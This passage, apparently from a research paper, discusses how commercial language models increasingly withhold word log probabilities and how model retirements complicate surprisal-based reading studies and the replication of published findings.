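Several leading commercial models no longer provide word probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log probabilities. It also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so any probabilities it returned for its answer would depend on that reasoning, which a human reader of the sentence never sees.

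The evidence for Google's models is a user's report, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, of getting log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

Some older OpenAI models still return log probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got them from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, along with the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This list is a poor substitute for surprisal because a reading study needs the probability of the word that appears in the text, and an implausible word such as "medication" in the sentence about the cure may not be among the top 20. Access is also temporary, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027 and GPT-5.1 in April.

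When companies withdraw models, published results become harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that the company would retire its older GPT-3 models in January 2024. The finding that plausibility ratings do not detectably improve N400 predictions beyond surprisal relied on GPT-3, so other researchers may have to test it with a different model.

Models with public weights avoid this problem, but their developers don't always release the base version. Binz and colleagues note that the latest Qwen generations have no base models in the larger sizes. In their tests, an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, best predicted people.
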